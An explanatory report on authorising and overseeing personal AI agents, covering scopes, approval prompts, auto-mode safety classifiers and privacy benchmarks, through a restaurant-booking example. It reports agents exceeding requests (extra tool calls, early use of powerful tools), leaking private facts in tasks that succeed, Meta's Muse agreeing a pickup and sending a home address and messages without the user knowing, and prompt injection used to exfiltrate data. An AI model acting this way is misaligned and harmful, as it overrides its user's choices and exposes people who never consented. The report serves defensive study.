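MiniScope always returns an answer, but Xu objects that a single smallest grant may not exist. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant permits only a proper subset of its operations. Two grants can both be minimal when each permits an operation that the other does not, and the definition then gives no reason to prefer either.

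Xu's example concerns BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets. An agent can read a project's basic details with either of two minimal grants.

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods permitted | 286 | 565 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

The numbers alone prove that neither grant contains the other. The first permits 144 methods that change something and the second only 61, so at least 144 − 61 = 83 of them belong to the first alone. The second permits 565 methods in total and the first only 286, so at least 565 − 286 = 279 belong to the second alone. (Xu classifies methods mainly by the type of web request they use, which may be why a "read-only" scope appears to permit 61 changes.)

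An integer program that minimises the number of methods, as MiniScope does, selects `bigquery`. A user who cares most about preventing damage would choose the other option, while one worried about exposing private data might also choose `bigquery`. The program can select one only because its designer has already decided which risk to count.

#### How common the problem is

Xu checked the tables that Google and Microsoft publish to show which permissions each operation needs. The tables cover 23,852 Google methods and 22,305 entries for Microsoft Graph, the interface to services such as Outlook and Teams. Xu then generated tasks from them and found that 3.2% of Google's resource tasks had no unique smallest grant. For Microsoft Graph, the share was 29.8% to 33.3%, depending on the kind of access. The highest figure is for personal accounts, which are the most relevant to personal agents, but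 it comes from only 24 tasks.

Competing minimal grants can also differ greatly in how much they permit. In half of Google's distinct cases, the widest minimal grant permitted at least twice as many operations as the narrowest. To edit a message in a Teams channel, an application can hold a minimal grant that covers 6 operations or one that covers 265. Microsoft's four-level privilege scale does little to distinguish competing grants, since it gave most of them the same level in Microsoft's two main kinds of access.

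Xu built the tasks from the vendors' permission tables, not from records of real agents. For Google, Xu treated all the methods of one resource, such as one type of record, as one task. For Microsoft, Xu grouped operations by the first parts of their web addresses. The percentages therefore describe the tables and don't measure how often an agent booking a dinner would face such a choice. Agents doing simple calendar errands may rarely face it.

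One of Xu's results supports starting with a small grant and asking for more later. In 23,448 synthetic workflows, each within a single Google service, taking the narrowest available grant at every step produced the smallest grant for the whole workflow 98.8–99.5% of the time. An agent that asks for scopes one at a time on Google's services should therefore rarely end up with more access than if it had known the whole plan at the start.

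#### Six models choose

Xu then asked six frontier models, each from a different company, to choose among grants that were all sufficient for the task. In the main test, each of 285 Microsoft Graph tasks came with a list of minimal grants and strictly larger ones, and an instruction to choose the grant with the least additional authority. Xu scored the 1,708 choices on four measures: how many operations the grant allows, how many of those change something, how many services it reaches, and whether it includes administrative functions.

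| Choice | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| A minimal grant | 99.0% |
| The grant with the fewest operations | 74.1% |
| A grant that was smallest on all four measures | 66.7% |
| A grant that another option matched on every measure and beat on at least one | 22.1% |

The models almost never chose a grant that contained a smaller sufficient one. Yet in more than a fifth of cases, they didn't choose an available option that was at least as good on every measure. These poor choices could still contain no smaller sufficient grant, because one grant can permit more operations of every kind than another without including all of the other's operations.

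In a separate test, the models chose only among minimal grants. When they saw just the names of the permissions, they picked the grant that allowed the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. When Xu also showed them how many operations each grant allowed, this rose to 79.9%. A harness could easily give the model that number, and a consent page could show it to the user.

The 99.0% is not directly comparable with the 70–83% that Zhu and colleagues found, because the tasks were different. Xu's models picked from a short list of grants that were all sufficient, while Zhu's had to assemble a grant from the full list of scopes. Real agents more often have to assemble a grant, so Xu's figure probably overstates how well they would do, as Xu's own caution about the format suggests.

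Xu recommends that systems such as MiniScope show the competing grants to whoever approves them. This could help a company's administrator, but someone trying to book a restaurant would probably just click through a choice between two technical permissions, so a sensible default matters more for them. Services could also remove many of these choices by adding intermediate scopes.

### What scopes cannot express

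The access the user wants to grant for the dinner is narrower than any scope on Google's lists. The table compares four limits the user wants with the closest ones available.

| The user's wish | Closest limit | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One sender: read only the sister's emails | `gmail.readonly` | Emails from everyone else |
| One purpose: use the calendar only to plan this dinner | None | Any other use of the same data |
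| One recipient: write only to the sister | `gmail.send` | Messages to anyone |
| One hour: have access only while booking | Expiry of the access token | Renewal with a refresh token |

Scopes can set some limits on data and time. Google has separate scopes for calendars that the user owns and those that others have shared, and certain Gmail scopes apply only while an add-on is running inside Gmail. But the service has to define each scope in advance for all its users, so Google can offer one for calendars the user owns but not one for a specific person, such as the user's sister.

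Limiting access by purpose is even harder. An agent that reads Thursday's events to plan a dinner makes the same request as one that reads them to build a profile of the user, so Google cannot tell from the request how the data will be used.

### Authorising a task

Several proposals would authorise a particular task or call instead of a standing class of operations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that authorisation should be decided at each tool call. A valid token would not be enough, because the decision would also depend on who asked for the task, what the call does and to what, its arguments, the time, and where the content that prompted the call came from.

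For the dinner, a task-level authorization might look like this invented example:

```
task:    dinner on 10 December, for two
expires: one hour after approval
allow:   see busy times, 10 December, 18:00 to 23:00
allow:   book one table for two, up to £60 a head
allow:   add one event on 10 December
allow:   send one email, to sister@example.com
```

Before each call, ordinary software would compare the operation, its arguments and the time with these lines. It would block an email to a stranger because of the recipient, a second booking because of the count, and a request for next week's busy times because of the date, even though the free/busy scope permits that request. If a malicious instruction in a restaurant's listing led to one of these calls, the software would block the call without having to detect the instruction. An email to the sister could still contain something private that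 she shouldn't see, so limiting the contents requires other methods.

Zhu and colleagues suggest extending MiniScope to read the arguments in the agent's plan, so that permission to send a Slack message could be limited to one channel or person. The Model Context Protocol rules allow a server to set the scopes a call needs based on the call's arguments. A booking site could require one scope for a free reservation and another for a prepaid meal, if it defined both.

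Someone still has to write the limits, and few users would do so for every errand. A model could derive them from the user's request, but it might misinterpret the request or set a limit too loosely. Zhu and colleagues kept MiniScope's permissions fairly coarse because they feared that detailed prompts would lead people to approve everything without reading it. A workable compromise might be for the harness to fill in limits that follow directly from the request, such as the date and party size, and prompt the user only for the rest.

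How much protection the limits give also depends on which software enforces them. If Google offered a token limited to one evening's busy times, a thief could learn nothing else with it. Google's current scopes don't allow that, so the harness or a separate gateway has to hold a broader token and apply the limit itself. This protects the user from a confused model, but not from someone who steals the broader token or takes over the harness.

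Surapani and colleagues identify two main unsolved problems, which are enforcement during a task and how to limit the combined effect of a series of permitted calls. For example, if an agent made a separate, authorised free/busy query for each dinner, after a year it would have a fairly complete record of when the user goes out.

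## When the agent acts alone and when it asks first

A user consents to a mailbox connection once. Later, the harness can pause a single tool call and ask the user whether to run it. Google can't tell whether the user approved a particular email, so only the harness can enforce that approval. If the user refuses to let the agent email their sister, the agent still has permission to send mail and could use it the next day.

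### Four approval patterns

In the strictest pattern, the agent asks before every call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026 and still offers it as a setting. In this mode, every file write and shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system) needs approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The Model Context Protocol specification similarly recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

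Other harnesses interrupt only for risky actions. In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier model that sorts tool calls into safe and risky, and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness returns to manual approval. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, which would extend this approach beyond programming.

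An agent that uses Google's MCP servers for Gmail and Calendar may need the user's permission only once, at sign-in. Google covers approval of individual actions in a separate guide for developers, and the agent asks again only if its developer adds an approval step.

In the last pattern, the agent never asks. Claude Code does this with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls unsafe in most situations. People use it to escape approval fatigue, where they see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

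### What a prompt has to show

Users can catch only the errors they can see in the prompt, and "Allow `confirm_booking`?" gives them almost no information. A useful prompt for the dinner would cover four things.

| What to show | In the dinner errand | An error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Confirm a table through the booking site | The agent is buying a prepaid meal |
| Recipient | The booking site and the restaurant | The agent has picked the wrong branch |
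| Content | Name, phone number, two people, Thursday at 19:30, "one guest has a peanut allergy" | The date is wrong, or the note includes other medical details |
| Whether the user can undo it | Free cancellation until noon on Thursday | The restaurant charges for late cancellation |

The harness can decide which calls need the user's confirmation by using the hints that MCP servers attach to their tools. In a March blog post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) suggest that a harness might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server and ask for confirmation before a destructive one. Under the specification, a harness must not trust these hints unless it trusts the server, because a dishonest booking site could label a payment tool as read-only.

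A server can also request confirmation itself, through a mechanism called elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets out two modes. In form mode, the harness shows the user a simple form and returns the answers. A booking site might respond to the agent's call with this request, invented here:

```
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
    "message": "Book a table for two on Thursday 10 December at 19:30?",
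    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "confirm": { "type": "boolean", "title": "Book this table" },
        "dietary": { "type": "string",  "title": "Dietary needs" }
      },
      "required": ["confirm"]
    }
  }
}
```

The harness must make clear which server sent the request, let the user edit the answers before sending them, and offer ways to decline or cancel. If the user declines, which is an explicit refusal, the site might offer another time. Cancelling means the user closed the form without choosing, so the site might repeat the request later.

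Servers must not use forms to collect passwords or payment credentials. To take a deposit, the site would use URL mode, which sends the user to a web page so the card number never passes through the model or the harness. The harness must show the page's domain and get the user's consent before opening it. An "accept" here means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the agent shouldn't report the deposit as paid until the server confirms it.

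The user may never see an elicitation. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, has a setting that can reject all such requests automatically (Vaughan, 2026, *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI*). An elicitation also can't protect the call's arguments, because the booking site has already received them by the time it asks for confirmation. To let the user stop the model from sending the sister's medical history, the harness has to show the user the arguments before it contacts the server, as the specification recommends.

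### How people respond to prompts

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested how well people judge requests for their data. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Participants chose the tools and data they thought the assistant would need for sample tasks, then answered 20 permission questions in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each question, they could choose to share the data always, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't require. Every question included a warning that this might happen.

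| Was the data necessary? | Did the participant think so? | Share of requests granted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

When people wrongly believed a task required a piece of data, they usually shared it. Even when they didn't believe this, they shared unnecessary data more than a third of the time. Only 3% of participants never shared too much. Participants were more careful with sensitive data, but this led them to withhold their social security number in 46% of the cases where the task required it. A prompt could help by explaining why a service, such as a restaurant, needs each item, although a model would probably write that explanation and could get it wrong.

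The researchers had asked participants about privacy beforehand, which tends to make people more cautious. Someone who sees prompts all day probably pays less attention than they did. The best field data comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they engage more with a plan for the whole task than with individual steps. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

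Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

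The exact rates may not carry over to personal agents. Anthropic was testing its own product, the testers had less to lose than people working on their own files, and a restaurant booking is easier to check than shell commands. But the decline over a session is what we would expect from approval fatigue.

Many users turn permission prompts off. Among Claude Code's users, 62% have used the mode without prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. A harness that asks at every call can therefore protect users less than one that asks rarely.

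### Whether software can decide for the user

Wu and colleagues also built a model to predict participants' choices. It combined OpenAI's o3-mini, which received a participant's earlier decisions, demographics and attitudes to privacy, with a second model that made recommendations based on people who had decided similarly. The researchers tested the combined model on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, counting only "always share" and "never share".

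The combined model matched 85.1% of these decisions. It matched 94.4% on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident. But across all requests, it would have shared 15.2% of the data that participants had refused to share.

The model's accuracy also depended heavily on having a record of the user's past decisions. Without one, accuracy fell to 66.9%, below the 69.3% that a program would have scored by always sharing, since participants chose to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 cases. A history from only one to four tasks raised the model's accuracy to 77.7%. A new agent could therefore start by asking, then automate similar requests once it has some answers. But a model that learns to match a user's choices can also learn to overshare as the user does.

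A questionnaire at set-up is a poor substitute for this history. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested whether nine models could reproduce the privacy choices of 1,000 real users from five studies, including Wu's. The models received each user's experience with AI and stated privacy attitudes, but none of the user's earlier data-sharing decisions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of the answers, compared with 36.3% without any information about the user. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the 85.1% for two-way choices.

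Larger models and more reasoning barely improved the predictions. Stated attitudes were often a worse guide than experience with AI, because people don't always act on the concerns they report. The predictions were least accurate for people with a lot of AI experience. Flemings and Annavaram suggest that the models treated familiarity with AI as a sign of willingness to share, when these users may be more restrictive. This is a problem for makers of personal agents, because their keenest customers may be the people whose choices are hardest to predict.

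A safety classifier such as auto mode's only has to detect dangerous actions, not predict what a particular user would be happy to disclose. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their tasks may explain part of the gap.

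The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers, and the user may not notice a miss because no prompt appears. It also might not stop an error that looks harmless, such as a booking for the wrong Thursday.

### Whether agents restrain themselves

Agents would need to ask permission less often if they did only what users asked. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how far seven models went beyond users' requests. Their benchmark has 720 requests in eight areas that involve private data, including email, banking and travel. For each request, annotators identified the smallest set of tools that would satisfy its literal wording. The researchers divided the number of tools the model called by the number in that set, so a model that called twice as many as necessary scored 2.

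| Model | Tools called, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 1.50 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1.65 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 1.65 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.74 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.96 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 2.39 |

DeepSeek-v3 also skipped more of the tools it needed than any other model, so its low score doesn't show restraint. The wording of the request mattered most. The models called almost exactly the right number of tools when requests were precise, but about 2.7 times as many as necessary when they were vague. "Sort out Thursday dinner" is therefore more likely to lead to unnecessary searches than "Find a table for two after seven on Thursday."

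A literal reading of the request is a strict standard, since a good assistant sometimes anticipates what the user will want next, but human raters judged 71.2% of a sample of 340 extra calls to be unwanted and 11.8% to be wanted. For vague requests, 63.9% were unwanted. Half of all the extra calls retrieved further information closely related to the request. A harness that automatically approves everything read-only would run most of these retrieval calls without asking the user.

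Giving the models an exact list of permitted tools almost eliminated the extra calls, but someone has to know the right list in advance. When the list included tools the task didn't need, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. Agents tend to use access they don't need, which is another reason for users to limit the access they grant.

The researchers also had four models review their own plans for the less precise requests. Asking a model to justify each call slightly worsened the ratio, from 2.28 to 2.42. Also telling it to remove unjustified calls lowered the ratio to 1.68, but the models then called only 89% of the necessary tools, down from 94%.

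An agent can use too much access by making extra calls or by choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for the second behavior in 544 scenarios, most of them about administrative or technical work. Each scenario offered three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would succeed.

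The models worked under five conditions: no guidance, an instruction to use the least privilege necessary, a privilege label on each tool (such as "administer, cost 9/10"), both the instruction and the labels, or an irrelevant label giving the tool's response time. The table shows how often a model used a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones, and how often it finished the task without using a powerful tool.

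| Model | Too early: no guidance | Too early: labels | Too early: instruction | Too early: both | Finished safely: no guidance | Finished safely: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
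| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Privilege labels reduced early use of powerful tools, while irrelevant labels didn't, so the models were responding to the information about privilege. But on most models, privilege labels alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, tried each of the three standard tools once and then used a powerful one, when repeating a standard call would have worked. With the instruction added, it more often tried a standard tool again.

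Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a low rate because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but leaves the task undone. Llama's rate was low because it often called tools that didn't exist. Labels alone cut its completion rate from 82.0% to 45.2%. Even with both forms of guidance, five of these eight models finished fewer than a third of the tasks without a powerful tool, though newer models may do better.

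A personal agent could face the same choice if the booking site's connector returned a temporary error. It could retry the connector or switch to the user's logged-in browser, which gives it far more access. The harness shouldn't leave that choice to the model.

### Which steps of the dinner should interrupt the user

A prompt is worth showing when

p × r × L > c

Asking first is worthwhile when p × r × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the action is wrong, r is the chance that the user notices the error, L is the loss that stopping the action would prevent, and c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose an interruption takes £0.10 worth of the user's attention. If users catch 17% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, a prompt is worthwhile when the expected loss, p × L, is above about £0.59. If they catch only 5%, the expected loss must be above £2. Unnecessary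 prompts therefore make the necessary ones less useful by making users less attentive.

| Step | Ask first? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check Thursday's busy times | No | The user has granted this, and the tool returns little else |
| Search for free tables | No | It changes nothing and needn't name the guests |
| Search the mailbox for the allergy | Yes, if memory has no note of it | It exposes other messages, and the user may know the answer |
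| Hold a table | No, if the hold is free and expires | It lapses if the user does nothing |
| Confirm the booking | Yes | It discloses personal details and may cost money |
| Pay a deposit | Yes, on the site's own page | It spends money |
| Add the dinner to the calendar | No | The user can easily delete it |
| Email the sister | Yes, showing the full text | The user can't take it back once she has read it |
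| Switch to the logged-in browser | Yes | It gives the agent much broader access |

If the allergy is in memory and nothing fails, the harness can show the booking and the email together, with a separate choice for each. This interrupts the user only once, unless the restaurant wants a deposit and the user must also go through a payment page. Both actions should require the user's approval, because by this point the agent has read private notes and text written by strangers. A commenter quoted on the Model Context Protocol blog proposes requiring approval in this situation for any action that could send data out.

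In the final message, the harness can list the steps the agent took without asking, such as "checked Thursday evening's busy times" and "searched for tables at three restaurants". If the list also includes "searched your email for your sister's name" when the allergy was already in memory, the user can see that the search was unnecessary and restrict the agent's access to the mailbox.

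## Who sees the user's data and how it leaks

Booking the dinner sends facts about the user and the sister to several companies. The table shows where five of those facts go if the agent uses a commercial model, checks the calendar with a free/busy tool and books through the booking site's connector. The connector operator runs the software between the agent and the service. It is often the service itself, but it can be a separate company.

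| Item | Model provider | Connector operator | Connected service | Final recipient | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free hours | Yes | Yes | The calendar service already has them, and the booking site gets the time searched | The restaurant gets the booked time | Thursday evening only |
| Allergy | Yes | Yes, in the booking note | The booking site gets the note | The restaurant gets the note | The food to avoid, without the sister's name or medical history |
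| Budget | Yes | Only if the search filters by price | The same | No | A price limit for choosing the restaurant |
| Location | Yes | The area searched | The area searched | No | A neighbourhood, not a home address |
| Payment details | Not if the user pays on the site's own page | No | The booking site or its payment company | Usually just the fact that the user has paid | Only if there is a deposit |

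The model provider receives the most data, including facts the agent never repeats to anyone. For example, if a memory search turns up the note about the sister's marriage, the provider receives that note.

Some products let the model see card details, though these don't have to reach it. Grok Bot, xAI's personal agent, fills in saved logins without showing them to the model. But in the Grok Bot app, the agent can see a saved card's number and security code so that it can type them at checkout, according to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*.

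A search query can give away private information about the user. If the agent searches the web for "peanut-free Vietnamese restaurant near Mill Road, table for two, Thursday 7pm, under £60", the search company can infer a peanut allergy, a neighbourhood, a budget and an evening when the user will probably be out. Searching for "Vietnamese restaurants in Cambridge" would reveal much less. The agent could then check the menus and prices itself, although it would have to open more pages.

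How much a phrase reveals also depends on what information the recipient already has. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "medical hardship", a seemingly vague phrase that a hospital's debt collectors can compare with clinical records. Similarly, a search company with a user's location history might be able to work out who the second guest is.

### What makes a disclosure proper

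The restaurant needs to know about the allergy even though it is medical information, so dividing facts into private and public doesn't help much with the dinner. In her 2004 paper *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum argued instead that every social setting has norms of appropriateness, which cover what people may reveal there, and norms of distribution, which cover where the information may go afterwards. A disclosure that breaks either kind of norm violates contextual integrity.

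Tests of agents mostly use a more detailed version from her later work. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) describes each flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject (the person it is about), type and transmission principle (the terms on which it is passed). Suppose the user and the sister are meeting because her marriage is ending, and the agent has that in memory.

| | The allergy | The reason for the dinner |
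|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agent, for the user | The agent, for the user |
| Recipient | The restaurant | The restaurant |
| Subject | The sister | The sister |
| Type | A food she can't eat | The end of her marriage |
| Transmission principle | Guests tell a kitchen what to leave out | She told the user in confidence |
| Proper? | Yes | No |

Whether the agent should share a fact can depend on who receives it. The agent should tell the restaurant about the allergy, but it shouldn't tell the sister's employer. A fixed list of sensitive facts can't make that distinction, because it would either block or allow the allergy for every recipient.

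The theory's weakness is that it relies on shared norms, and some of the norms for personal agents don't exist yet. Few people would object if the user told a restaurant about the sister's allergy without asking her. It is much less clear whether the user may give a model provider the sister's news about her marriage. One could compare the provider to a telephone company, which carries a private conversation without taking part in it. The comparison weakens the longer the provider keeps the text and the more it does with it.

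The user read the consent page and approved the scopes, but the two most sensitive facts in the errand are about the user's sister, who never consented. If she mentioned the allergy in an email to the user's Gmail account, Google has it too, since Google's *Privacy Policy* lists email that users receive among the content it collects. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) points out that agents work better the more they know about the user's friends, family and colleagues. That gives agents a reason to collect more about people who have no account and no settings to change.

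Asking the sister for permission before every dinner would be impractical. Contextual integrity at least gives the agent a standard that accounts for the terms on which she shared the fact, and not only for whether the user clicked "allow". The user can help by keeping the stored note short. "One regular guest can't eat peanuts" is just as useful for booking restaurants and doesn't name her.

### How often agents break these norms

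Ngong and colleagues checked every stage of an agent's task, including the final message. They wrote 62 scenarios about a fictional user, Emma, whose agent can read her email, calendar, contacts and files. In one, Emma asks the agent to tell her manager that she is ill. The agent needs the manager's contact details, but its searches also return a fertility appointment and emails about IVF. Across seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the final message leaked information inappropriately in 24–40% of scenarios. When the researchers counted the earlier stages, they found violations in 82–94%.

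Most of the violations came from Emma's own requests, which contained more than the task needed, and from tools that returned too much data. Fewer came from over-broad queries by the agent. Since the researchers wrote Emma's requests, some of the violations were probably built into the test and unavoidable for any model. The measured rate also depends on the counting method. For GPT-5, a keyword search found violations in 53% of scenarios, while a model acting as judge found them in 82%. The finding about tools is more useful because developers can fix that problem, in this case with a calendar tool that returns only free/busy times.

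Three other tests focused on what data reached other people. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) generated messages, purchases and chats for 48 invented people, with secrets that each had shared only with certain others. A model then posed as someone who wasn't supposed to know a secret, such as the date of a surprise party, and had up to ten turns to get it from the secret owner's assistant. The researchers counted a leak only if the assistant revealed the whole secret.

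Staab and colleagues built a separate benchmark with the same name. It has 986 sequences of four to eight tasks, with new emails and events arriving between them. Each sensitive fact has a list of people allowed to know it. The agent never sees the list and has to infer it from the situation. It can complete every task without telling anyone outside the list.

In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 936 tasks in 11 apps, including Gmail, WhatsApp and Booking. To decide which facts to protect, they had a model judge each disclosure from the viewpoints of a strict, a moderate and a relaxed person. They kept only the facts that all three would withhold and then checked each case against the text of a privacy law.

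| Test | Tested | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngong and colleagues | 7 models | Scenarios with a leak in the final message | 24–40% |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | 5 models | Conversations that revealed a whole secret | 15.8% on average |
| Staab and colleagues | 6 models | Single tasks with a leak | 10.5–31.9% |
| | | Sequences with at least one leak | 47.1–87.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | 12 agents | Tasks with at least one leak | 32.5–94.4% |

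Guo and colleagues designed the tasks in the last row to provoke leaks. They reworded requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that makes sense on its own. They then kept only the tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenClaw, had leaked something. An ordinary errand would leak data less often.

Comparisons within the test are more informative. Claude Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code and 43.6% in OpenClaw, so the leak rate depends on the harness as well as the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash, in Google's own harness, had the highest rate. When the researchers ran every task five times, Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once on 46.0% of them, so one run without a leak is weak evidence that an agent won't leak on the next.

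#### Leaks in tasks that succeed

Agents mostly leak data on tasks they complete successfully. In Staab and colleagues' tests, 85.6–92.3% of leaks came on tasks where the agent had achieved what the user wanted. All 12 of Guo's agents completed at least 93% of their tasks. Users who check only the result can therefore miss a leak. For example, a user who confirms that a restaurant table is booked would not notice that the agent had put two sentences about a divorce in the "special requests" box.

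Staab and colleagues' pilot study with OpenClaw includes a case very similar to the dinner. An agent sending out the itinerary for a family reunion disclosed health needs, a separation and a proposal to people who shouldn't have known, including a vendor. The researchers describe three ways such leaks happen. The agent may give more detail than the task needs, or put a fact where too many people can see it, such as a group thread or the description of a calendar event. It may also leave the fact out but include enough context for the recipient to guess it. An event called "Dinner, to talk about the separation" on a calendar that the user's colleagues can see would leak in the second way, even if the agent never sent anyone a message.

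The chance of a leak grows as an agent does more tasks. The best model in these tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash, avoided leaks on 89.5% of single tasks. If each task were an independent chance to leak, it would complete six tasks without a leak about 51% of the time (0.895⁶). The measured figure, for sequences that averaged six tasks, was 52.9%. For Kimi K2, the worst model, the same calculation gives 10%, and the measured figure was 13.0%. Leaks therefore seem to be spread fairly evenly across tasks rather than concentrated in a few hard ones that a user could learn to avoid.

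#### Which facts agents protect

Agents protect facts that look like secrets much better than facts whose sensitivity depends on the situation. On average, Guo's agents leaked protected credit card details 17.1% of the time and American social security numbers 29.4% of the time, but they leaked booking details 76.5% of the time and personal preferences 84.7%. They also leaked medical records less often than general personal information.

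The dinner is exposed to this problem because it consists almost entirely of preferences and booking details. An agent might be fairly careful about mentioning an allergy and still tell the restaurant who is coming, why, and where they are going afterwards. Among the apps, protected facts leaked most often from the calendar and ended up most often in WhatsApp.

#### Telling the agent to be careful

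In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' test, instructing assistants to protect the user's secrets cut the average leak rate from 15.8% to 5.1%. The instruction also reduced how often they wrongly withheld a secret from people who were allowed to know it, from 35.8% to 27.8%. But one model, Kimi K2, leaked more under direct questioning with the instruction than without it.

Staab and colleagues tried a similar instruction on three models and found almost no benefit. The share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash it fell. The results may differ from Mukhopadhyay's because the tests differed. In Mukhopadhyay's test, someone asked for obviously sensitive secrets, so a model with a warning had a clear request to refuse. In Staab's tasks, nobody asked for the information, and the agent had to notice while writing an ordinary email that one of the details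 didn't belong there. An agent has to do the same when it books a restaurant.

Even where the instruction worked, the memory search still retrieved documents containing secrets in about 62% of turns with people who had no right to them. In those turns, the model had the secret in its input but didn't repeat it. Staab and colleagues got much better results with a planning stage that checks each disclosure before the agent acts. This is one of several defences that don't rely on the model's ordinary judgement.

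### Honest errors

An agent can leak private data without being attacked. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a stranger came to his house late at night to buy it. Grantham-Philips reports that Muse had accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb didn't know about any of this. Meta later contacted him to discuss what had gone wrong.

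Sellers routinely give buyers their address, so neither the type of information nor the recipient was unusual. But the seller had not himself decided to invite someone round at a time when he would be at home. A sensitive-data filter would have had to block every pickup to prevent this one. An approval prompt showing the address, the buyer and the time would probably have been enough.

In another case, Shane Mac, a technology chief executive, connected Grok Bot to his bank account, and his balances and spending ended up in his company's Slack, the workplace chat service. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to Mac's agents sharing one cloud computer. The Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (InternetUA, 2026) instead attributes it to a mix-up over chat names.

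Both explanations may be right. A shared computer could put bank data within reach of an agent that posts to Slack, and a mix-up over names could then send the data to the wrong channel. Bots normally share one computer, according to Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*. The same guide recommends a separate Bot for each distinct job or set of tools, such as an "Expense Manager". Users could easily assume that other Bots can't reach the data of a finance agent with its own name and conversation.

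If someone runs one agent for family matters and another for work on the same computer with the same connections, a single mistake could send a sister's news to the user's colleagues. Gemini made a milder version of this error in the FORGETMENOT audit, when its emails included stored facts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The surest precaution is not to connect a bank account and a company chat to the same set of agents.

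### Hostile content

Prompt injection lets an outsider deliberately cause leaks like these, which otherwise happen by accident. It is most dangerous when an agent can access private data, reads text written by strangers, and can send data out. If the model follows an instruction in that text, it can use the user's access to fetch private data and the user's connectors to send it out.

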